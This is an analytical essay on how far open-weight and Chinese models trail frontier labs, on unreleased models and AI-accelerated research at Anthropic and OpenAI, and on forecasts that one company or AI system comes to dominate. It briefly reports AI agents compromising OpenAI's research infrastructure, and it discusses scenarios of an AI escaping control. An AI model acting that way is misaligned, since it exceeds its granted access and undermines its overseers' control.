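The yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) compares the best American and Chinese models by their Arena ratings. The American lead was 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rounds this to a fall "from nine to two percent in thirteen months" and argues that a country gains little by sacrificing safety for a lead that disappears so fast. The lead was 2.7% in the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7%, although the gap was larger than a year earlier.

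A percentage of an Elo rating has no real meaning, because only the differences between ratings predict votes. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change no prediction but would turn the 2.7% into 1.6%. In February 2025 the best American model had 1,385 points and the best Chinese one 1,362, according to The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption*. With that 23-point lead, the American model would win 53% of votes. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's best model by 39 points, enough to win 56%. If ratings were around 1,200 in January 2024, the 9.3% lead then was about 110 points, enough to win 65%. Nearly all the narrowing therefore happened in 2024. Votes on chat answers also don't reflect many differences in ability, so the small gaps of 2025 and 2026 don't show that Chinese models were nearly equal at harder work.

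The Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are similar because the best Chinese models are mostly open. In April 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, according to Epoch AI's data. When *How far behind are open models* excluded non-Chinese open-weight models, the results since mid-2024 barely changed. Before then, Meta's Llama models kept the open-weight lag shorter than the Chinese one.

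### A forecast of a zero gap

*Prediction* (Dborin, 2026), published in June 2026 by the AI vendor Doubleword, forecast that open-weight models would catch up on 3 December 2026. It found that their lag on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's main ranking, had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on that date.

Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 of the firm's benchmarks. The average lag was flat over the whole period, at just under five months. Most of the improvement on the main index came from programming, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. The lag grew moderately on most other tests.

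On the day itself, Raschka found a lag of 93 days, but on the Progress Index rather than the Intelligence Index, so this is not an exact test of the forecast. The Intelligence Index's tests change between versions, which makes it less suitable for comparisons over time and casts some doubt on the trend line too. Still, an open-weight model three months behind on one of the firm's general indices is unlikely to be level on the other. Kimi K3 had come close in July, scoring 57 on the Intelligence Index according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026), against 60 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then released better models, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65.

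The flat average did better than the falling line. Extending the line into 2027 would also have the odd result of putting open-weight models further ahead of closed ones every month. Followers can catch up quickly while they learn a skill that leaders already have, as they did with programming, but that is no reason to expect them to continue past the leaders at the same speed.

### Steady convergence or repeated cycles

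Several measurements suggest that the gap is steadily narrowing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch study that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at less than a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the capability gap had fallen from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. But *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had been growing since. It found the same pattern on public and private benchmarks.

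Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) explain such reversals as cycles in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* A leading developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents. For each era, they chose benchmarks that were current at the time and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model.

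The first two columns below come from their account, except for the 17 months, which are counted from an assumed start in March 2023. The last column is the catch-up time divided by the average number of days between the leaders' releases, which was 213 in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third.

| Closed model and the open-weight model that matched it | Time to catch up | Leaders' releases in that time |
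|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 2.4 |
| o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 2.9 |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era. However, the catch-up time has not fallen when counted in the leaders' releases instead of months. The leaders also sped up, so a follower five months behind in 2026 may be as far behind in ability as one nine months behind in 2024. The doubling time of METR's time horizons also fell by about half, from seven months to 3.6, which is consistent with this.

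The halving is based on three cases and depends on the choice of benchmarks. On several of the tests in *How far behind are open models*, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 had already matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. If 4.3 is used instead of 8.5, catching up took slightly longer in the third era than in the second. The trend must also reach a limit, because one more halving would bring the time below two and a half months. Epoch AI uses three months as a typical length for a training run, not counting the time needed to work out what to copy.

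The idea of cycles is more convincing than the exact trend. It explains why Llama 3.1 405B tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before OpenAI's reasoning models opened a new gap. It also means that the gap will look too small if measured just before a breakthrough and too large if measured just after. To stay far ahead, a developer would need to find new methods faster than its rivals could copy the old ones.

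### How followers manage with a tenth of the compute

Many open-weight developers have around a tenth of the leaders' computing power. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considered three ways they might make up for having less: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. An approach narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

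Invention probably doesn't explain how Chinese labs stay within months of the leaders. A shortage of chips does push their researchers to find more efficient methods, and DeepSeek has invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computing power. But testing an idea at scale takes chips, and the biggest advances, such as scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

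Rivals can sometimes copy an AI advance quickly. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival within seven months with only a rough description of how it worked. The rival scored about 80% on a standard test, against 90% for the original. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and Epoch very roughly guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

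Researchers take ideas with them when they change employers, but they move to the leading labs as well as from them, and leaders also read the papers that followers publish. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need months for training, while the leader kept improving its own models. Epoch therefore doubts that published methods and hired talent could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

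Distillation, or training on the leaders' outputs, favours followers more clearly, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. The term originally meant training a smaller model on the probabilities a larger one gives to every possible next token, but a company that only buys access usually sees just the finished text. Distillation can work with a modest amount of text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some four billion tokens, to distil R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens.

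Epoch looked at a few cases to estimate the benefit of distillation. Olmo 3, an open-weight model whose training included distillation, beat comparable models while using a sixth as much training data, though other improvements contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Epoch guesses that the saving is several-fold for broad ability, and it can be far greater for narrow skills such as mathematics. But distilled models tend to know fewer facts, and a follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

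A several-fold saving fits the measured lags fairly well. If methods become six times as efficient each year and spread at once, a tenfold deficit in compute costs 15 months. If distillation makes the deficit equivalent to a threefold one, the lag is

ln 3 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.61 years, or about seven months

That lag is close to the lags on private tests and in hacking. It is longer than the lags on public benchmarks, where trailing developers can also prepare for the questions.

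### Could a follower pass the leader?

A follower that only copies can't get ahead, because it needs something to copy. Epoch AI points out that copying could still help it pass the leader later, by saving money it can spend on its own inventions.

A follower would need substantial inventions of its own to catch up with the leader, even if it could absorb everything in the leader's latest model within four months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, or nearly five points every four months. At the faster pace between April and November 2026, the four-month rise is about nine points. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that ten times the compute adds 15 points, so to draw level the follower must find improvements equivalent to multiplying its compute by two to four. If it publishes its weights and methods, the leader can copy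 those improvements and apply them with ten times as many chips.

Passing the leader at one task is easier than passing it overall, and Kimi K3 did so for a time at building web pages. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) gives a 35–45% chance that an open-weight model briefly takes first place in the general rankings in 2027. It puts the chance of an open-weight model holding first place for a quarter of the year at only 13%, because the typical lead lasts about seven weeks and the large closed developers would soon respond.

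A developer that got ahead might also stop publishing its models' weights. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta turned away from open weights after Llama 4. The open-weight lag depends on which developers publish their weights, as well as on how close the developers are to each other. It could therefore grow even as competition between developers became closer, and it might not shrink if a Chinese company took the lead but kept its best model closed.

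### If leaders restrict access

Distillation depends on leaders selling access to their best models. A leader could keep a new model for itself or offer it only to chosen customers, and security concerns already give developers a reason to do so. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. If followers lost the whole benefit of distillation, their disadvantage in the calculation above would rise from threefold back to tenfold, and the lag would roughly double, from seven months to 15. This would take time, because followers could keep learning from older models. They would also still know that the leader's results were possible, and the leader's former employees could still tell them how to achieve them.

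Withholding would cost the leader some of the revenue that pays for its chips. It would also make the published lags misleading. Suppose a leader releases its last public model in January but keeps improving its private ones, and an open-weight model matches the January model in May. Epoch's method would show no lag, because no public model is better. Raschka's would show a lag of four months in May, which would grow by a day every day until an open-weight model beat the January one. Neither figure would depend on how far ahead the leader's private models were.

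## What unreleased models and automated research show

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The Axios article, published on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

Some of what these models can do is already public. A mathematician at Anthropic used a private research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A private OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results show that the private models are very strong, but not how far ahead of the public ones they are, because companies can use far more computing power on a problem than their customers do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating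 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who puts the difference at something like 10,000 times. A public model with the same computing power might achieve some of the same results.

### How long developers hold models back

METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026, produced a rare public chart that includes private models' scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the private models have the same dates as public ones, probably because each pair comes from the same pretrained model. The gap within each pair is 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or about three weeks of progress at the current pace of 29 points a year. This is much less than "far more powerful" suggests, but the chart can't include anything Anthropic finished after the investigation.

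OpenAI kept its Astra model private for at least several weeks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company was running reinforcement learning experiments on Astra in July. After 7 August it confined Astra to high-security research systems, because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI staff have said early use of Astra moved their plans forward by about six months. OpenAI may not have gained six months on its rivals, though, since a rival with a similar model could also move its plans forward. Anthropic restricts who can use its Mythos models, so many customers have no set date for getting access.

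Private models change the measured lags in a simple way:

true lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the public frontier in early December. Assuming Moonshot released it as soon as it was ready, the true lag was nearly four months if the leader was holding back its own best model for three weeks, and nine months if the leader was holding it back for six months.

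If Anthropic and OpenAI delay their releases by similar amounts, the gap between their private models would be about the same as the gap between their public ones. For example, if two companies tied on public tests, and one had a private model three months ahead of its public one while the other's was two months ahead, their private models would be only a month apart. Mills's sources describe both companies as in the same position, which fits two leaders better than one. But leads at the top of the public rankings typically last only about seven weeks, so even a small difference in release delays could change which company is actually first.

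### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether private models are speeding up AI research comes from METR's visit to Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free in this work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

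METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

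Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. The private models' scores make that argument hard to maintain. dprkay suspects a mixture of a jump and a faster pace, and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

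METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80% estimate, because Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of this material could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain after seeing it. Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could help rivals, which suggests that the company believes it has useful methods they lack.

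The investigation also showed that a company's public statements can lag behind its private estimates. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. However, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

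The difference mattered because a twofold speed-up is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

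### The companies' own figures

OpenAI measures how often AI agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

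These numbers come from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). For similar figures in its September report, OpenAI had another AI system judge whether each task succeeded and estimate how long a person would have needed, and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Researchers choose what to delegate, so the rates also depend on what they think an agent can handle. The true improvement is larger than the figures suggest if researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same length, and smaller if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

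According to the September report, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices by mid-August, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. But very little of their output was planning, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the work agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

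Anthropic has instead estimated how much of the work AI leads. Its September post on measuring the pace of AI development put Claude's share at 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd, extending this trend, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. That forecast rests on only six months of very rapid growth, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

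The two companies' percentages show that both were automating research quickly in the same months. They can't be compared to determine which company has automated more, because an agent could complete 46% of the short tasks it receives while leading almost none of the research.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

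If better methods account for a share *s* of progress and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the total pace requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

(1 + *s*) / *s*

The factor is 3 if methods account for half of progress and 2.5 if they account for two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's best guess is about 10, which is like giving every researcher ten days for each day outside the company. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

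Such reports have a poor record. In spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported that they were four times as productive, but Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI was speeding up their work about 1.55-fold. Better models have arrived since then, but Cotra deduced the figure of 10 from METR's result and did not measure it separately. The figure would be too high if part of the doubling came from something other than AI.

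One candidate is the extra research chips that Tadepalli thinks Anthropic would have given its faster researchers. By Tadepalli's formula, labour would have to be five to seven times as fast for methods to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If Anthropic also doubled its research compute beyond the earlier trend, labour three to four times as fast would be enough. A rival with the money could then buy part of the speed-up, even if its own AI was less useful for research.

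nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, goes further and doubts that AI assistance is the main cause. The pace of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI took the lead. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled once. Anthropic may simply have been later to get the full benefit of reinforcement learning.

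This explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers and its view that other factors contributed in late 2025. It also fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, its big advance of spring 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, whose title describes the size of that advance, quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved. But METR's 80% refers to the current acceleration and rests on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. Human research may well have started the speed-up, and AI may now be sustaining it.

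### Would a doubled pace produce one winner?

Suppose a developer with a three-month lead doubles its pace and its closest rival doesn't. Over the next year, the leader makes what used to be 24 months of progress and the rival makes 12, so the gap grows from three months of progress at the old pace to 15. At the end of that year, the rival is at a level the leader passed seven and a half months earlier. The gap grows much less if the rival also speeds up within a few months.

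| When the rival also doubles its pace | Gap after a year, in old-pace progress | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Not within the year | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| Six months after the leader | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| Three months after the leader | 6 months | 3 months |
| At the same time | 3 months | 1.5 months |

A gap of 15 months would be obvious to users. At the old pace, it equals about 19 ECI points, more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If time horizons doubled every seven months at that pace, the leader's would be about 4.4 times as long as its rival's. A time horizon ten times as long would require a gap of about 23 months, so the leader would have to progress at double the old pace for about 20 months while its rival stayed at the old pace.

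It would take less time if the speed-up kept growing, as Cotra thinks it may. If the leader moved at twice the old pace for six months and four times that pace for the next six, the gap would reach 27 months within the year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards METR's result as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is close, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubled pace without an obvious bottleneck is evidence against the strictest version of the view that chips limit research, though a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress later.

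The public data don't resemble the top row of the table. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on the ECI in November 2026, after a year in which Anthropic had supposedly progressed twice as fast as before. So part of Anthropic's acceleration must have gone into catching up, or OpenAI sped up too.

The gap between the leaders and the rest has not clearly widened either. If the leaders had doubled their pace in late 2025 while open-weight developers kept to their old one, a four-month lag would have grown to eight months within a year. On public tests, the lag was still about three months in December 2026. These tests make open-weight models look better than they are, and the estimates use different indices, but we should still have seen the lag double. Followers have evidently sped up as well, perhaps by copying the leaders' methods and perhaps by using the leaders' public models in their own research.

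Both routes depend on access to the leaders' best models, which the leaders can keep private. Two or three companies with strong private models could then pull away from everyone else while staying close to one another. The evidence of automated research at both Anthropic and OpenAI fits this outcome better than a single leader, although the lags between public models don't yet show such a split.

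### Pauses, withheld releases and limits

Safety problems have already delayed the leaders. On 20 July 2026, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs needed and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI disclosed a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

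A company that pauses for 12 days while its rival continues loses only about an eighth of a three-month lead. If it had been progressing at twice the old pace, it also gives up a little over three weeks of progress at the old pace. But a rival only a few weeks behind could move into first place.

When a company pauses one project, its research continues. When OpenAI put extra restrictions on Astra in August, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models received 17% more, which offset about 85% of the loss. OpenAI notes that researchers will find other uses for chips they can't use as planned. Some of that work probably helps the next frontier model, so a company may lose less progress than the length of its pause suggests.

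Withholding a finished model can widen a developer's lead while making it look smaller. The developer's public ranking would fall, but its researchers could keep using the model and its rivals could not distil it. The lead might not widen if the lost revenue would have paid for chips the developer needs. Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep future frontier models inside their companies, and Mills describes a compromise in which outsiders get access through products for business, science and mathematics.

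A limit on every developer would work differently again. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits, and Dario Amodei has argued for controlling the pace of frontier development. OpenAI had already asked in *AI progress and recommendations* whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches self-improving AI.

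Who gains depends on how the limit is designed. If every developer stopped for six months, their order and the gaps between them would stay the same. If every developer had to stop at the same level of capability, the leader would reach it first and the others would catch up while it waited. If only American companies stopped, a Chinese developer six months behind could draw level, if it didn't need new American models to learn from. Government vetting before release would mostly delay public models, so it would have the same mixed effect as withholding a release, unless it also covered use inside the company.

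None of these rules would work well without better information about private models. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to report publicly on their progress towards self-improving AI. If those reports used a common method and included unreleased models, outsiders could compare companies' private progress directly. They can't do that with METR's account, which is heavily redacted and covers only one company.

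## Published probabilities and scenarios of a single dominant system

Forecasters can't see private models, but some have published probabilities that one company or one AI system will end up far ahead. These range from 3% to 64%, in large part because the questions differ in who has to be ahead, by how much and for how long.

### One company, five years after AGI

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a probability that an event will happen. The main figure Metaculus reports is the median, so half the forecasters give a higher probability and half a lower one.

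One question in the series, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024), is about the world economy. will_aldred (2024) asked a parallel question about armed force, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*

| Date | One AI company dominates the world economy | An AI company is a military power |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 7% (32 forecasters) | – |
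| December 2024 | 7% (54) | – |
| January 2025 | – | 10% (55) |
| July 2025 | 3% (58) | – |
| November 2025 | 6% (70) | 6% (59) |
| June 2026 | 5% (78) | 5% (65) |

With so few forecasters, a handful of new ones can move the median by a few points, so the changes in the economic forecast aren't evidence of a trend. The forecasters also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. In July 2025 the middle half of their answers ranged from 1% to 14%. In October 2024 the mean on Metaculus was 14.1%, twice the median, because a minority thought economic dominance fairly likely.

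The series assumes that AGI does not cause human extinction, so it excludes cases where a runaway AI kills everyone. This probably makes little difference. In October 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of extinction within five years of AGI at 1%. Even if a single dominant AI caused the extinction in all of those cases, including them would only raise the 5% to about 6%.

The restriction to companies may matter more. No company would be dominant if a government took over the best AI project and used it to dominate the world economy, or if an AI system escaped everyone's control. Metaculus users gave an 11% chance that a government project would develop the first AGI.

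These forecasters also expect AGI to change the economy fairly slowly. Their median forecast is that the world economy will be growing by 7.4% a year five years after AGI, and that about 40% of Americans will still have jobs. At that rate, the economy takes almost ten years to double, compared with four in Christiano's "gradual" transition. Anyone who expects much faster growth than Metaculus users has a reason to put the chance of economic dominance above 5%, because a leader can quickly outgrow everyone else only if very fast growth is possible. Only 35 people made the growth forecast, and 28 made the employment forecast.

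It may be impossible to settle these questions on time. Both close on 1 January 2036, so five years can have passed since the arrival of AGI only if it arrives before 2031. In June 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was December 2032, which would be too late. By October the median had moved to November 2030, less than two months before the end of that year. Unless Metaculus extends the deadline, there is close to an even chance that the questions will close before they can be settled. About 1,900 people have forecast the arrival date, compared with 78 for economic dominance.

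The probability also depends on what "dominate" means. A company that produced a tenth of the world's output would be far larger than any in history, and many people would call it dominant. One that produced more than half could outgrow everyone else combined. The first outcome is much more likely than the second, so two forecasters using different thresholds can give very different probabilities without disagreeing about the future.

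### Who gets to AGI first

Forecasters are much more confident that no company will dominate after AGI than they are about who will build it first. The table compares forecasts from two dates on Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) with *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a market on Manifold, where people bet play money.

| Developer | Metaculus, 2025 (61 forecasters) | Metaculus, June 2026 (78 forecasters) | Manifold, November 2025 (60 traders) |
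|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | 34.6% | 33.1% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% | 21.6% | 29% |
| Anthropic | 18.2% | 26.4% | 12% |

No developer has much more than a one-third chance. Manifold and Metaculus also had different favourites, perhaps partly because Manifold's market pays out on whoever has made the most progress if nobody has built human-level AGI by 2030. Anthropic rose on Metaculus in a period when it took first place on Arena, so forecasters may be following the current rankings.

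Reaching AGI first is a much smaller achievement than dominating the economy. If no developer but the first could dominate, a 5% chance of dominance would mean that the first developer dominates about one time in 20. Google's chance of reaching AGI first and dominating would then be 33% × 5%, or less than 2%.

### A market at 64%

Traders in another Manifold market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, give the highest probability, 64%. The market resolves yes if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before a second superintelligence exists.

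The market's probability is compatible with a 5% chance of economic dominance by one company because the market has no deadline, concerns AI far beyond human ability, and allows the winner to be an AI system that nobody controls. It also counts outcomes in which that system kills everyone, which the Metaculus series leaves out.

But the price is weak evidence. The market had only 18 traders, and one who thinks 64% is much too high may have to tie up play money for decades to profit from betting against it. The market's creator will decide the outcome by personal judgement, trying to match the intention of Jacy Anthis, who made the original prediction. In the comments, one trader asked whether two systems that were each far beyond humans in different fields would count as one superintelligence or two. Anthis answered that a superintelligence must be general, since otherwise some existing programs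 might qualify. His answer doesn't settle how general it must be, or how to compare its power with a government's.

Some published percentages aren't forecasts. For example, the share of Sytsma's simulated runs that end in a 100-fold income gap depends on the ranges Sytsma chose.

### Four weeks in front

FutureSearch, a company that uses AI agents to research questions and estimate probabilities, has forecast a much weaker kind of lead. When the writer Scott Alexander tried the service for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it sent out three agents and read 16 websites in the first two minutes, and answered after five.

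FutureSearch's *By what date will OpenAI release a model that is widely regarded* (November 2026) estimates when OpenAI will release a model that leads on more than half of the major benchmarks at once for at least four weeks after release.

| OpenAI releases such a model by | Probability |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | 10% |
| 15 June 2027 | 25% |
| 31 March 2028 | 50% |
| 31 December 2030 | 75% |
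| Ever | At most 90% |

The last row follows from FutureSearch's 90th percentile, which is "never", meaning that FutureSearch gives at least a 10% chance that OpenAI never does this.

The main argument for an early success is that OpenAI has much stronger models in private. One of them scored 0.875 on the BenchCAD 2.0 test, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 0.594. The main argument against is the four-week condition. Developers release new models every two to six weeks, and a rival only has to win back enough tests to end OpenAI's majority. OpenAI's safety checks can also cause delays. In September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

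According to these figures, if OpenAI hasn't succeeded by mid-June 2027, it has a one-in-three chance (25 ÷ 75) of succeeding in the next nine and a half months. If it still hasn't succeeded by the end of March 2028, it has an even chance over the next 33 months, which is a lower chance per month. This drop makes sense if repeated failures would suggest that the competition is too close for anyone to lead so many tests for a month.

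The condition is a low bar for dominance, because OpenAI could meet it with a one-point lead on each test and lose first place on the 29th day. But the forecast covers only OpenAI. The chance that some developer meets the condition must be at least as high, and is probably much higher, since Anthropic led more of the main rankings than OpenAI did in November 2026.

### Has GPT-6.2 Astra met the condition?

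FutureSearch made its forecast shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and regarded such a model as a possible early success. The release improved OpenAI's position but didn't put it ahead on most tests. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Arena, Epoch AI and the GDPx test.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra's place |
|---|---|
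| GDPx, specialist work | First (19.3%, against 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks | First |
| AA-3D, interactive 3D scenes | First (1318 against 1271) |
| AA-Robotics | First (79 against 75) |
| ECI | Tied for first |
| Intelligence Index | Second |
| CritPt, physics | Second |
| HLE-Diamond, expert questions | Second |
| AA-Omniscience, factual accuracy | Second |
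| Arena, web development | Fifth |
| Arena, AI agents | Seventh |
| Arena, chat | Outside the top 15 |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads four of these 12 tests outright and ties for first on a fifth. The four weeks run until mid-December, but a model that started them without a majority can't hold one throughout. So OpenAI will almost certainly need a later model to meet the condition, and the 10% probability for mid-January now looks too high.

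The question doesn't list the "major" benchmarks, so the verdict could depend on which tests a judge counts. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, state of the art in software engineering, among other fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put it three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's software engineering index, but two points ahead on the overall ECI. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index. Judges could therefore have disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra led on a majority of benchmarks, depending on whether they counted the tests OpenAI chose.

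Topping benchmarks also doesn't mean a model can do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Why 25% and 5% are compatible

A 25% chance of a four-week benchmark lead by June 2027 is compatible with a 5% chance that one company dominates the world economy after AGI. For a benchmark lead to become economic dominance, it would have to grow, last for years and bring the company an enormous share of the world's income before rivals and governments could stop it.

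Suppose there is a 75% chance that some developer leads most benchmarks for four weeks by the end of 2030. Suppose also that such a lead has a 20% chance of growing into a tenfold lead that lasts a year, and that a company with a tenfold lead has a 30% chance of turning it into economic dominance. The chance of all three is

0.75 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%

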